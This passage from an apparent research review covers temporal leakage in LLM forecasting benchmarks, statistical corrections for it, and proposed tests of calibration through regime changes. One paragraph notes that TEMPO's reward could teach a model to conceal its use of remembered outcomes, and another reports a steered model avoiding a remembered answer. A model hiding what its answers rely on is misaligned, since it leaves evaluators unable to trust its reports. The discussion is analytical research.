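Date-limited search gave the best Brier score and by far the most leakage. On the newer questions, nearly all of that leakage must have come from the pages the search found. TimeSPEC removed most of the leakage and kept most of the improvement in the score. It also reduced leakage on the older questions for the other two models, from 8.9 percent with search alone to 1.0 percent for Kimi K2.5, and from 4.7 to 0.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.

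However, TimeSPEC can check only what the model writes down. The model that makes the final forecast still has its memory, and reading the question may be enough to trigger it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that TimeSPEC blocks leaked knowledge but does not remove it. An experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that the blocking may also be incomplete, since forecasts still benefited from memory when the written reasoning showed no leaked knowledge.

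A test on share prices raises the same doubt. Qwen3.5-35B ranked groups of five companies by their returns from December 2019 to June 2020, when the pandemic upset markets. Random rankings would average 0.5 and perfect ones 1. The model scored 0.704 with a date instruction and 0.613 with TimeSPEC. Zhang and colleagues regard 0.613 as what an honest analyst could have achieved before the pandemic. But in *TEMPO* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026), the same model with a date instruction scored 0.497, no better than chance, on stocks from after its training cutoff. Some of the 0.613 may therefore still come from memory, though the comparison doesn't prove it because the stocks and the period were different.

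*TEMPO* trains a model to avoid citing facts from after a given date. If any response in a group cites such a fact, the reward depends only on the number of these facts. Once no response does, the reward depends mainly on accuracy. This training reduced the share of claims that came from after the date to 0.6–3.7 percent, from 2–13 percent with a date instruction. But the models could have learned the outcomes of the training questions before this training began. A response that followed a remembered outcome without mentioning it would have earned the full reward for accuracy, so the method could also teach a model to conceal its use of remembered outcomes.

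### Steering features inside the model

Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Forecasting With LLMs*, tried to change how a model uses its memory by intervening in its internal activity. They used sparse autoencoders, which break this activity down into many features, some of which correspond to recognizable concepts. They gave two models old prediction-market questions and compared cases where a model chose the market's favorite at the time with cases where it chose the eventual outcome instead. Features more active in the first set of cases might represent awareness of the date. They then held such a feature at a high level while the model wrote its answers.

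Suppressing the models' knowledge of the real outcome did not reliably change their answers to the prediction-market questions. This is Merchant and Levy's most important result for testing calibration, because such tests use questions like these. They suspect that the models never stored what people expected at the time, so there was nothing to replace the suppressed outcome.

The method worked better on open-ended questions. One model was asked which three firms the satellite company Viasat might want to buy as of October 2020. It named Inmarsat, the actual target, in five of eight responses, but in only two with the feature amplified. For Microsoft as of January 2021, mentions of Activision Blizzard fell from seven of eight to three. Suppressing features linked to hindsight had no useful effect. Stronger amplification garbled the text, for example by inserting Chinese characters into English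 words. Merchant and Levy don't consider steering alone a complete solution.

In one of the steered Microsoft responses, the model's reasoning still included the Activision purchase, labeled it "Not known in Jan 2021", and then suggested other companies. The model still had the memory but was now avoiding the answer. A forecaster without that memory could reasonably have given Activision some chance, so a model that avoids whatever it remembers would give too little probability to events that happened.

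## How much does leakage inflate a score, and can it be corrected?

Researchers who can't keep outcomes out of a test on past events could estimate how much the leak improved the score and subtract it. But a good score can come from skill, leakage or recency. Recency is legitimate background knowledge, which is greater for questions closer to the training cutoff. Training data that ends in December, for example, covers more of the background to a question about the following January than to one about the following October. Zhang and Stadie prove in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that scores alone can't separate the three, and they test two corrections that use outside information.

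### Honest models that fail the usual check

Researchers usually check for leakage by comparing a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. If the model does better on the older questions, they suspect that it memorized the answers. But a model's background knowledge also becomes more outdated as questions move further past the cutoff, so a model that hadn't memorized any answers could show the same pattern.

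Zhang and Stadie tried the check on questions whose answers the models could not have memorized. They took 1,646 yes-or-no questions from the archive of ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark. All the questions resolved between July 2024 and July 2026, and each had a crowd forecast made before it resolved. They scored each model by subtracting its Brier score from the crowd's, so higher is better and 0 means a tie. For each of five models, they kept only questions that resolved at least 30 days after the model's cutoff, split them at the median date, and compared the model's scores on the two halves.

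Four of the five models did significantly better on the older half, by 0.044 to 0.061. An auditor using the usual check would have wrongly concluded that all four had memorized the outcomes, which occurred after their training text ended. The fifth, MiniMax-M3, had a gap of only 0.017, which could be chance. It had the latest cutoff and so the shortest test period. When Zhang and Stadie restricted every model to that period, March to July 2026, all five gaps were between 0.001 and 0.017. GPT-5.5's gap fell from 0.061 to 0.008.

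The size of the gap depended on the period the test covered and hardly at all on the model. Zhang and Stadie attribute the gaps to recency. A change in the questions may also have contributed, for example if the crowd found the later ones easier, but that would not be leakage either.

The same ambiguity affects a result about share prices. In *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, Wang (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna only a company's ticker symbol and some dates, and asked whether the company's shares would beat the market around an earnings announcement. The model was right 59.2 percent of the time for announcements before its cutoff and 53.3 percent for those after it. Memory is the most likely explanation, since the prompt contained nothing to analyse, but a model could also legitimately know more about how companies were doing shortly before its cutoff than after it.

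Wang has better evidence from hiding the companies' names. When an agent based on Google's Gemini knew the names, it earned 0.33 percent per announcement before its cutoff and lost 0.26 percent per announcement afterward. The gain disappeared when the names were hidden. This isn't conclusive, because hiding a name also removes legitimate background knowledge about the company.

### Why more questions don't help

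Let m be a model's average Brier score on questions from before its cutoff, and m₀ the score it would have had without leakage. The inflation is B = m₀ − m. A test measures m but not m₀, which could be anything from m to 1, the worst possible score. B could therefore be anything from 0 to 1 − m. Adding questions makes the estimate of m more precise but does not narrow this range.

Scores from after the cutoff don't narrow it either, because nobody knows how recency and the difficulty of the questions changed over time. Suppose a model has a Brier score of 0.14 before its cutoff and 0.19 after. At least three histories fit:

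| What happened | Score before the cutoff without leakage | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| The model honestly knew more about the earlier period | 0.14 | 0 |
| Both periods were equally hard, and outcomes leaked | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| The earlier period was harder, and more leaked | 0.24 | 0.10 |

The theorem assumes only that leakage improves the average score before the cutoff and has no effect after it. Further assumptions could narrow the range. For example, if the model without leakage would do at least as well as someone who always answers 50 percent, m₀ is at most 0.25 and the inflation in this example is at most 0.11. That upper bound is still five times the improvement of 0.021 that Turtel and colleagues got from training on the log score.

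So equal scores before and after a date also don't rule out leakage. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, asked four models whether 675 late-stage cancer trials would run to completion. Claude Opus 5.5 ranked the trials almost as well when their results were posted from 2025 on (AUC 0.886) as when they were posted by 2022 (AUC 0.915). But every trial had reached its main completion date before Claude's cutoff, and Claude returned the exact eight-digit registry number for 69 percent of the trials when shown only a trial's design, without its name or number.

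Claude's AUC was 0.722 on 136 other trials, whose status became final in December 2025 or later. Some of that drop may be because these trials were harder to predict, since they had been running longer and many stopped for business reasons.

The way researchers write their questions matters too. *Test of Time*, by Zhang, Dev and colleagues, reports that scores on questions written by a language model can change over time very differently from scores on fill-in-the-blank questions taken from the same material. According to Zhang and Stadie, scores on the model-written questions did not decline after the cutoff, even though the models had seen the material.

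### What a partial memory is worth

Zhang and Stadie also derive how much leakage improves the score on a single question. Let h be the forecast the model would make without leakage and y the outcome. Suppose leaked information pulls the forecast a fraction w of the way to the outcome:

p = (1 − w)h + wy

The remaining error is p − y = (1 − w)(h − y). If b₀ = (h − y)² is the Brier loss without leakage, the loss with leakage is (1 − w)²b₀, and the gain is

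b₀ − (1 − w)²b₀ = b₀w(2 − w)

A model that remembers the outcome perfectly has w = 1 and gains all of b₀. A model with w = 0.5 gains 75 percent of b₀, because halving an error divides its square by four. The gain is 51 percent with w = 0.3 and 19 percent with w = 0.1. A vague association between a company and bad news can therefore inflate the score by a good part of what a clear memory of the company's bankruptcy would.

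The gain also depends on how wrong the honest forecast was. Take an honest forecast of 10 percent and w = 0.3:

| Outcome | Loss without leakage | Forecast with leakage | Loss with leakage | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.397 | 0.413 |
| It doesn't happen | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The same strength of memory improves the score 81 times as much when the event comes as a shock, which makes leakage especially harmful to tests of forecasting under regime change. In the earlier example, where a crisis raises the frequency of an event from 10 to 60 percent, a model that keeps forecasting 10 percent has an expected Brier score of 0.490. Leakage with w = 0.3 improves that to 0.240. A forecaster who knew the new rate and reported 60 percent every time would expect the same score, so the Brier score would not distinguish a model that missed the crisis entirely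 from one that adjusted to it perfectly.

In ordinary conditions, the same leakage improves the expected score only from 0.090 to 0.044. Zhang and Stadie similarly prove that leaked text can inflate an ideal learner's score greatly in volatile periods but hardly at all in stable ones.

Leakage can worsen measured calibration while improving the Brier score. In ordinary conditions, a forecast of 10 percent on every question is perfectly calibrated. With leakage, the forecast rises to 37 percent for the tenth of events that happen and falls to 7 percent for the rest. Every event forecast at 37 percent happens and none forecast at 7 percent does, so the ECE rises from 0 to 0.126 while the Brier score halves. In the crisis, leakage lowers the ECE from 0.50 to about 0.41. Real leakage would vary between questions and blur this pattern, but a better Brier score on old events doesn't show that calibration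 improved. The corrections for leakage can't repair an ECE, because they work on losses averaged question by question and the ECE isn't such an average.

By the same formula, leakage can also distort comparisons of a model before and after training on a scoring rule. Even though both versions learned from the same text, leakage doesn't cancel if the training changes how much the model relies on its memory. Suppose training raises w from 0.2 to 0.4 and teaches the model nothing else. Its gain from leakage rises from 36 to 64 percent of b₀. On old questions with an average b₀ of 0.20, the Brier score would improve by 0.056 with no improvement in forecasting. No study appears to have measured whether scoring-rule training has this effect.

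### A jump at the cutoff

One way to correct for leakage is to measure how much a model's loss jumps at its training cutoff, a method economists call regression discontinuity. The model's real forecasting ability should fade gradually as questions move past the cutoff, but leakage stops there because the training data contains no later outcomes. If average loss approaches 0.16 just before the cutoff and starts at 0.19 just after, the inflation at that point is 0.03.

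This method assumes that, without leakage, the loss would pass through the cutoff without a jump. Under that assumption, it measures leakage only for questions that resolved just before the cutoff. To correct a score on events from years earlier, researchers would have to extend the leakage-free curve backwards from the period after the cutoff, and the result would depend on the curve they chose. Zhang and Stadie tried this for a version of GPT-4o on dated programming problems. The correction ranged from −0.175 to +0.102 depending on the type of curve and the period they fitted it to, so they didn't use it.

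The jump can also understate leakage. Outcomes from the last weeks before a cutoff may hardly appear in the training text, because little of what people wrote about them had been collected. And some outcomes just after the cutoff are nearly certain before it, such as the result of an election with decisive polls. Zhang and Stadie count knowledge of those polls as recency. But if the model is supposed to forecast from some months earlier, the polls are also leaked information, which the jump doesn't capture.

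### A comparison with a clean model

The other correction, called difference-in-differences, uses a second, clean model whose training ended before the test period, so it can't have memorized the outcomes. Suppose the tested model's loss rises from 0.14 before its cutoff to 0.19 after, while the clean model's rises from 0.18 to 0.20 on the same questions. The clean model's rise of 0.02 estimates the change that would occur without leakage. The remaining 0.03 of the tested model's rise is leakage, so its corrected loss before the cutoff is 0.17. This method can correct the whole score, not only the part near the cutoff.

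The clean model may be worse overall, because the comparison uses only changes in performance. But without leakage, its performance must change over time by the same amount as the tested model's. A model too weak to use recent knowledge loses little as that knowledge ages, so the comparison counts the other model's benefit from recent knowledge as leakage. When Zhang and Stadie compared Qwen3.5-35B with GPT-5, they estimated an inflation of 0.020, well within the range expected by chance. When they substituted the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, the estimate rose to 0.055. If the clean model's performance fades faster than the tested model's, the estimate is too low.

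A program that can't memorize anything can also be a poor comparison. Fezzi used a statistical model based on decision trees, and its AUC fell from 0.789 on the trials with the oldest results to 0.550 on those with the newest. The model relied on the number of patients in the registry, which for a stopped trial counts only those who joined before it stopped. That number revealed the outcome in the older trials. The newer stopped trials had run longer and enrolled more patients, so it no longer did, and the drop in AUC doesn't mean the newer trials were harder.

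Versions of one model with different training cutoffs are more natural to compare. Yan, Tang and colleagues trained such a family in *DatedGPT* (2026) and used it to predict share returns. The resulting Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, was 3.20 when each year's predictions came from a version trained only on earlier text, and 3.65 when the newest version made the predictions for every year. The difference includes the effect of anything else that changed between versions, but it estimates the effect of leakage much more directly than a comparison of two time periods does.

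For commercial models, researchers have to use whatever cutoffs exist. Fezzi compared Claude Opus 5.5, with a cutoff in June 2026, and GPT-5.5, with a cutoff in December 2025. On trials whose status became final between those dates, when only Claude could have seen the outcomes, Claude's AUC was just 0.010 higher. On trials that became final later still, it was 0.237 higher. If memory explained Claude's lead, the lead should have been larger on the earlier trials. But only 9 of the 43 later trials had stopped, so luck probably accounts for part of the large lead.

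### Planting leakage on purpose

Nobody knows how much leakage inflates the scores of real models, so Zhang and Stadie introduced leakage deliberately. They further trained two copies of Qwen3.5-35B on the same 95 million tokens of text, with news-style documents about forecasting questions mixed in. One copy's documents stated the outcomes, which were removed from the other's so that it gained the same recent background knowledge without the answers. The researchers used 988 questions on which the original model was not already confidently right, and randomly assigned each question between 0 and 64 documents.

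The copy that had read the outcomes gained more as the number of documents rose. With no documents, the difference between the copies was −0.003, which is effectively zero. With one document, its Brier score was better by about 0.01, with sixteen by about 0.04, and with 64 by 0.063. Zhang and Stadie found the same pattern in Hubble, a set of models trained from scratch with test questions planted in their text, where sixteen copies of a question raised accuracy by 21 percentage points.

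The gain also grew with the honest error, roughly as the formula predicts. At 64 documents per question, it was 0.010 on the fifth of questions where the copy without outcomes had the smallest errors and 0.128 on the fifth where it had the largest. The formula predicted an even larger gain on that last fifth. The pull towards the outcome was about 0.5 on the easier questions but only 0.16 on the hardest, possibly because the model gave less weight to surprising news.

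This weakens the point about shocks but doesn't overturn it. With w = 0.16, leakage improves the score by 0.24 on a 10 percent event that happens, while even with w = 0.5 it improves the score by less than 0.01 on one that doesn't. Also, the documents were the only source of the planted outcomes, whereas a real war or crash would appear in far more text than a typical event. That could raise w on the questions where the forecast without leakage was worst.

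Both date-based methods worked. The copy with planted outcomes showed a jump of 0.052 at the date where those outcomes ended. The other copy had gained recent knowledge, but its jump was 0.012, no larger than chance would explain.

But the average inflation per question was only 0.024, less than half the jump. Part of the rest of the jump came from the mix of outcomes in the documents, which were 83 percent "no". The model learned to lower its probabilities by about 9 or 10 percentage points, even on questions it had read nothing about. This barely hurt its Brier score before the cutoff, when 17 or 18 percent of events happened. After the cutoff 35.5 percent happened, and the lower forecasts made the score worse by 0.028. A jump can therefore reflect worsened scores after the cutoff as well as inflated scores before it.

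This side effect is also a small example of structural anchoring. The model learned a base rate from past outcomes and applied it to a period with a different one. It learned this by predicting text, not from a scoring-rule reward, so the result doesn't show that reward training would have the same effect.

### Estimates for current models

Zhang and Stadie then applied both methods to commercial and open models. For four models, they measured the jump at each model's own cutoff, using MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7 for comparison. For five, they compared the change around July 2025 with GPT-5's. The last column gives the smallest inflation each test would detect 80 percent of the time.

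| Model | Method | Estimated inflation | Smallest reliably detectable |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Jump at own cutoff | −0.009 | 0.077 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | Jump at own cutoff | 0.022 | 0.111 |
| GPT-5.4 | Jump at own cutoff | −0.051 | 0.098 |
| GPT-5.5 | Jump at own cutoff | 0.034 | 0.053 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Comparison with GPT-5 | 0.020 | 0.098 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | Comparison with GPT-5 | −0.016 | 0.047 |
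| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Comparison with GPT-5 | −0.034 | 0.062 |
| GLM-4.7 | Comparison with GPT-5 | −0.031 | 0.052 |
| MiniMax-M3 | Comparison with GPT-5 | 0.000 | 0.046 |

None of these estimates is significantly above zero. Those for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 are significantly below zero, which suggests that GPT-5's performance without leakage declined faster than theirs and that the comparison could miss some leakage.

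Zhang and Stadie did find leakage in GPT-5.5, using a different design. They asked it about past questions and compared its answers with forecasts archived by ForecastBench from two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.1. Those models submitted their forecasts before the questions resolved, so the forecasts can't contain leaked outcomes. GPT-5.5's advantage over them was 0.078 larger in the 90 days before its cutoff of 1 December 2025 than in the 90 days after (95 percent confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124).

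They offer two reasons why the first design gave GPT-5.5 only 0.034. Because their cutoffs are in January 2026, MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7 could have memorized the same outcomes, so subtracting their scores would remove some of the leakage. The comparison between companies is also noisier.

The evidence for the jump is good but not overwhelming, because only 60 questions resolved in the 90 days before the cutoff. Jumps at dates with no cutoff reached 0.048 in size, and some were statistically significant, so the confidence interval probably understates the uncertainty.

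The mix of questions also changed. At least 213 of the 339 later questions resolved in the 30 days from 31 December, presumably because many had a year-end deadline. If GPT-5.5's advantage were smaller on such questions, a jump could appear without any leakage. But the jump should then be largest when measured at 31 December, and it was only 0.037 there, close to the 0.036 that a single jump at 1 December would produce.

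Even if the jump is real, adding 0.078 to GPT-5.5's Brier scores on old events would not correct them properly. That figure applies to the months just before the cutoff, and the planted outcomes produced a jump about twice the actual inflation per question.

### What a null result leaves open

The tests that found no leakage could easily have missed an important amount of it. Even the most sensitive test would reliably detect only an inflation of 0.046 or more, and would usually miss one as large as the 0.021 gain from scoring-rule training.

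The comparison for Qwen3.5-35B could also miss leakage, because the developer gives the model's cutoff only as 2026. The model may therefore have memorized outcomes from both before and after July 2025, and leakage of the same size in both periods would cancel out.

Leakage about shocks is especially hard to detect in an average score. The comparisons with GPT-5 used 265 questions from before July 2025. Suppose ten of them concerned events that happened but would have been forecast at 10 percent without leakage, and that w was 0.3 on those ten and 0 on all the others. Leakage would improve the average Brier score by 0.016, which is far too small to detect, but it would improve the score on those ten questions from 0.81 to 0.40. A researcher who found no significant leakage overall, and then used those ten questions to study how well the model anticipated a crisis, would be using the most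 contaminated part of the test.

### If the world changes at the cutoff

The jump method assumes that performance without leakage changes smoothly at the cutoff. That assumption would probably fail if a regime change fell on the same date. Zhang and Stadie don't examine this case, so this is an inference from their assumptions.

In the example with two regimes, suppose the rate of events rises from 10 to 60 percent on the day of the cutoff, and a model with no leakage keeps forecasting 10 percent. Its expected Brier score rises by 0.40, from 0.09 to 0.49. If this happened on a fifth of the questions, the average rise would be about 0.08, as large as the one for GPT-5.5.

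Scoring the model relative to the crowd removes the jump only if the crowd makes the same mistake. If the crowd moves to 60 percent, the model falls behind it by 0.25 on each affected question. The method would then count the model's failure to adapt as leakage, and correcting for it would make the model's scores from before the crisis look worse than they were. A change that made events easier to predict would instead hide real leakage.

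A regime change that unfolds over several weeks satisfies the assumption in theory, because the loss rises continuously. But a test that compares the 90 days on each side can't distinguish a steep rise from a jump.

Economists meet a similar problem when two policies take effect at the same threshold. *Difference-in-Discontinuities* (2024) analyses the remedy of measuring the jump in an earlier period, when only the other policy applied, and subtracting it. This assumes that the other policy's effect stays constant over time. A war or a crash has no such earlier period, so its effect has to be estimated from a clean second model, which assumes that the change hurts both models equally. If the clean model moved to 25 percent in the example while the model under test stayed at 10, the comparison would give a leakage estimate of 0.13 on the affected questions even though there was no leakage.

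Comparing models with different training cutoffs can help separate leakage from a regime change, because leakage should produce a jump at each model's own cutoff, while a regime change should affect all models on the same date. In the comparison with MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 had a jump of 0.034 in December 2025. GPT-5.4 had a jump of 0.030 on the same date, although its training text ended in August, so it could not have remembered outcomes from the months just before the jump. Neither jump is statistically significant, but because they are similar in size, something other than memory, such as a change in events or in the questions, may have affected both models that December.

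## What training and testing would show calibration through a change?

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, an August 2026 survey of the field, lists calibration under changing conditions as work still to be done. Researchers could address it directly by training copies of one model on different scoring rules, using only questions that resolved before a fixed date, and then testing them on questions from a later period in which something changed.

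Much of this design already exists. Turtel and colleagues compared five scoring rules, giving every copy of the model the same training questions, prompt and sampling settings. Their questions run from July 2024 to January 2026, so they could be split around a change in the world. Researchers could train on questions that resolved by the end of April 2025 and test on forecasts made from May onwards, a period that includes the June war between Israel and Iran. The base model's original training text would also have to end before the test period.

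### Which copies to compare

| Copy | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Untrained | Whether training helped at all |
| Untrained, then recalibrated on the training outcomes | Whether training did more than correct a general bias |
| Trained to be right, with no score for probabilities | Whether the scoring rule mattered, or only the practice |
| Trained on the Brier score | How the usual reward performs |
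| Trained on the log score | Whether larger penalties for surprises help |

The recalibrated copy matters most because the log and Brier rewards helped mainly by reducing bias, which recalibration can also correct. Each trained copy needs several runs because calibration varied considerably between random seeds.

Researchers should set the date of the change and the list of affected questions before they look at any forecast. People who know neither the forecasts nor the outcomes could draw up the list. It has to include questions where a change was possible but didn't happen, or a model that always predicts change would look good.

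The test also needs unaffected questions from the same weeks, because a model's background knowledge keeps aging even without a break. If the Brier score worsens by 0.02 on unaffected questions and by 0.10 on affected ones, the break probably accounts for about 0.08 of the 0.10.

### Before, during and after the break

Forecasts made before the break show whether the model assigned a reasonable probability to change. Forecasts made while the news is coming in show how quickly it revises. Later forecasts, made once articles treat the new conditions as established, show whether its probabilities match the new frequencies. These later forecasts are needed to distinguish a model that adjusts slowly from one that never adjusts, because both could score equally badly in the first weeks.

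Each copy could also forecast every later question twice, once with current articles and once with articles from before the break. The difference in score would show how much the current articles helped.

ECE is a poor measure for periods this short, because with 100 questions chance alone would produce an ECE of around 0.1. The average forecast minus the share of events that happened is less noisy, and the Brier score can be used to compare copies directly.

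| Affected questions after the break | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Score-trained copies keep their lead over the recalibrated copy | Training taught something that survives the change |
| They lose that lead, and all these copies get worse | Training mostly taught the old frequencies |
| They do worse than the untrained copy | Training strengthened the anchoring |

### Why the number of events matters

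Suppose the test has 300 affected questions, 30 on each of ten events, and one copy's Brier score is better than another's by 0.03. The difference between the two copies has a standard deviation of 0.2 from question to question. If the questions were independent, the standard error would be

0.2/√300 = 0.012

and the lead would be 2.6 standard errors, which most researchers would call significant. But questions about the same event tend to go well or badly together. If the correlation between them is 0.3, the variance grows by a factor of

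1 + (30 − 1) × 0.3 = 9.7

The standard error is then 0.036, so the lead is only 0.8 standard errors. The 300 questions carry as much information as 31 independent ones.

Researchers can get the right interval by resampling whole events, keeping each event's questions together. In daily data without clear events, they can resample blocks of consecutive days. *Calibration-Induced Degeneracy in LLM Financial Forecasting* (Mohanty, 2026) used 20-day blocks.

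Under the same assumptions, reliably detecting a lead of 0.03 would take about 110 events, or about 105 with unlimited questions on each event. Detecting a lead of 0.10 would take about ten, so the test could more easily detect a model that missed breaks almost entirely than one that was slightly slow. A single war counts as one event, however many questions it produces. Smaller breaks, such as court rulings, are common enough to provide the events needed.

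### Where to run the test

Researchers could run the experiment on live questions, on a frozen archive or in a simulator. For *HINDCAST*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) built a frozen archive from Reddit.

| Setting | What it rules out | What it costs | Can researchers choose the break? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live tournament or ForecastBench | Knowledge of outcomes, from memory or search | Months of waiting | No |
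| Frozen archive | Search results from after the forecast date | Building the archive once, then little | Yes, among past breaks |
| Simulated world | Any memory of the outcome | Computing time | Yes |

*OracleProto* (2026), a framework for testing forecasters, grades other test designs on two of these trade-offs: whether forecasts come before outcomes, and whether resolved questions remain valid for newer models. Live tests do well on the first and badly on the second. An archive can be replayed, but each new model may need questions from after its own training cutoff.

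**Live tournaments.** In Metaculus's FutureEval series, AI forecasters ("bots") and professional human forecasters answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. A one-point lead means that the leading side gave the actual outcome about 1 percent more probability than the other, in relative terms.

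The summer result has a p-value of 0.935, which implies a standard error of about 3 points. It is therefore compatible with a true lead of 6 points for either side. The tournament also compares whole systems, so it can't show what training on a score contributed.

Some of the tournament's rules would interfere with a test for anchoring. According to the Metaculus analysis of the spring season, the standard prompt for bots includes the claim that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". A bot that stayed too close to the current state might only be following the prompt. The site also rejects numerical forecasts that put almost no probability inside the allowed range, so bots avoid the penalty for some of their worst forecasts, possibly including the runaway growth forecasts that did so much damage in the epidemic tests. Competitors can also change their bots during the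 season, but the proposed test needs frozen copies.

**ForecastBench.** The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for differences between the questions that people and models answered. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing models that keep improving with human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the institute lists the same weakness among its caveats and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026. It also planned to ask for quantiles, which would help reveal errors in the tails.

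Many forecasters see the market price, which is a more serious problem for a test of regime change. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction platforms, and the main leaderboard's prompts include a price from ten days before the forecast is due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analysed 423,396 of the resulting forecasts. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after correction for the number of tests.

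The benchmark's baseline models scored 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it, on a 100-point index where always answering 50 percent scores 50. Repeating the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. A copy that saw the price could appear to adapt to a break just by following the traders, so the proposed test should withhold the price.

*HINDCAST* contains 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026. A model forecasting a resolved Polymarket question can read only posts and comments made before the forecast date. Access to the archive improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models tested, with Qwen3-32B's falling from 0.234 to 0.179 (lower is better). The exception was a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, whose score rose from 0.256 to 0.318.

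The archive controls what a model can look up, but the model could still have learned the outcomes in training, so Ye and colleagues chose models older than the test period. The archive itself may also contain some hindsight, because it keeps only posts with enough votes or comments, and some of those votes or comments may have arrived after the forecast date.

The researchers' choice of questions would be a bigger problem in a test of breaks. They told a language model how each market had resolved, had it check whether earlier posts supported that outcome, and kept only the markets with strong support. This removes surprises, including any break that Reddit users didn't expect.

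They also balanced the outcomes. In the original pool, 83 percent of resolved markets ended in no, but the final set has 106 yes and 110 no. If the selection were otherwise random, questions with a correct forecast of 20 percent would resolve yes 54 percent of the time in the balanced set, so a calibrated model would look badly underconfident about change.

The results show why a test needs false alarms. Many of the entertainment questions asked whether a song would reach number one that week, and nearly all resolved no. Models without the archive stayed near the base rate and were usually right, but models with it treated fans' enthusiasm as evidence and moved away from the right answer.

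An archive also lets researchers move the forecast date. When Ye and colleagues moved it from a quarter of the way through each market to the end, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose only from 61.0 to 63.4 percent. Either the archive held little new evidence or the model made little use of it. Comparing the model's forecasts with market prices on the same dates could help show which.

A simulator like ForecastBench-Sim could run the same world many times with and without a break, which would solve the shortage of independent events and prevent leakage. But a simulated break follows rules that a programmer wrote, so success in simulation may not carry over to real news. A sensible order would be to compare many training methods in simulation, test the best few on archived news, and then freeze the models trained with those methods and keep them in a live test until a break occurs.

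### Scoring against other models' forecasts

Live tests would be much faster if researchers didn't have to wait for outcomes. Hege and Kutyniok (2026), in *Proxy Scoring Enables Benchmarking LLM Forecasters Without Waiting for Outcomes*, score each forecast against a combination of other models' forecasts. They average the log odds and then move the result further from 50 percent, because averages tend to be too close to it. On existing data from language models, these proxy scores correlate strongly with Brier scores, predict future performance almost as well as Brier scores do, and vary less over time. Himmelstein (2021) studied a similar idea with human crowds.

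This works as long as the models' errors mostly cancel out, but after a break the models may all share the same error. Suppose an event now has a 60 percent chance, but four models still forecast 5, 5, 8 and 10 percent. Averaging their log odds gives 6.7 percent, and multiplying the averaged log odds by 1.5 gives a proxy of 1.9 percent. A fifth model that has adjusted to the change and forecasts 60 percent has a squared distance of 0.34 from the proxy, compared with 0.001 for a model that forecasts 5 percent. The only correct forecast therefore ranks last, and the multiplication makes the error worse by moving the proxy further from 50 percent.

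Forecasts may be anchored to the same source. Dominus found that 77 of 531 sets of ForecastBench forecasts had a correlation above 0.95 with the market price. A proxy built from such forecasts would largely measure closeness to that price. Proxy scores could still help screen out weak models in calm periods, but they can't show whether a model stays calibrated through a change.

### Changes to the training

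Several changes might help a model through a break, though the evidence for some of them comes from other kinds of model.

| Change | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| CRPS as the reward | Language models trained to predict numbers |
| Extra weight or penalties on the tails | Weather models |
| Simulated breaks | Neural networks trained on artificial sequences |
| Training in date order | A language model trained on Polymarket questions, with no separate results for a break |
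| Continual retraining | Language models tested on text and benchmarks from different years, not on probability forecasts |

A weighted CRPS can emphasize the upper tail by counting thresholds above a chosen level more heavily, and honest forecasts still get the best expected score. In the earlier example of the cautious and bold forecasts, doubling the weight above 300 cases would raise the bold forecast's CRPS from 82 to 129 and leave the cautious one's at 27.

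A weighted score may still favor forecasts that separate cases well over forecasts with calibrated tails, so Wessel and colleagues also tried penalizing poor tail calibration directly. Across a set of forecasts, their penalty compares how often outcomes passed a threshold with how often the forecasts implied they would. It also checks the forecast distribution above the threshold.

A simulation shows why this involves a trade-off. Wessel and colleagues mixed two flawed forecasts, one calibrated only overall and the other only for high values. Training on the log score put 72 percent of the weight on the first. The resulting mixture scored better on average than either forecast alone, but it was calibrated neither overall nor for high values. Penalizing overall miscalibration moved the mixture towards the first forecast, and penalizing miscalibration for high values moved it towards the second.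 No mixture was calibrated in both respects. A correct forecast would incur neither penalty, but this model could not produce one.

The penalty would be harder to use on a language model. The wind forecasters trained on 21 months of data from 124 weather stations, with roughly 2,000 readings above the threshold. Turtel and colleagues used 32 questions per training step, so if 2 percent of questions came from a crisis, just over half the steps would contain none. Reinforcement learning also rewards each response individually, while the penalty is calculated over a set of forecasts. Even if the penalty worked, it would match the tail to how often extremes happened in the past, and a regime change can alter that frequency.

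Genewein and colleagues showed that networks can learn to detect breaks when their training contains enough of them. For a language model, the breaks could come from a simulator or from invented news. A good test would leave one kind of break out of training. If training on simulated epidemics and currency collapses also made a model better at handling a simulated war, the model would have learned something more general than the signs of those two kinds of break.

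Training in date order limits leakage and ends with the most recent conditions. Continual retraining also adds new outcomes as questions resolve. The case for it is based partly on Thomas and colleagues, who tested 19 models on 12 dated benchmarks. Predicting a model's next yearly score from its latest one gave errors about a third smaller than predicting it from the average of all past years. But they measured accuracy on tasks such as classifying patents, and calibration may change differently over time. Using the latest score also assumes the next one will be similar, so it would fail if conditions changed sharply.

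Retraining takes time to work. Suppose an event's frequency jumps from 10 to 60 percent, and a forecaster always reports the frequency over the past 12 months. After three months it reports 22.5 percent, which makes its expected Brier score 0.14 higher than if it reported 60 percent. With a three-month window, it would report 60 percent by then.

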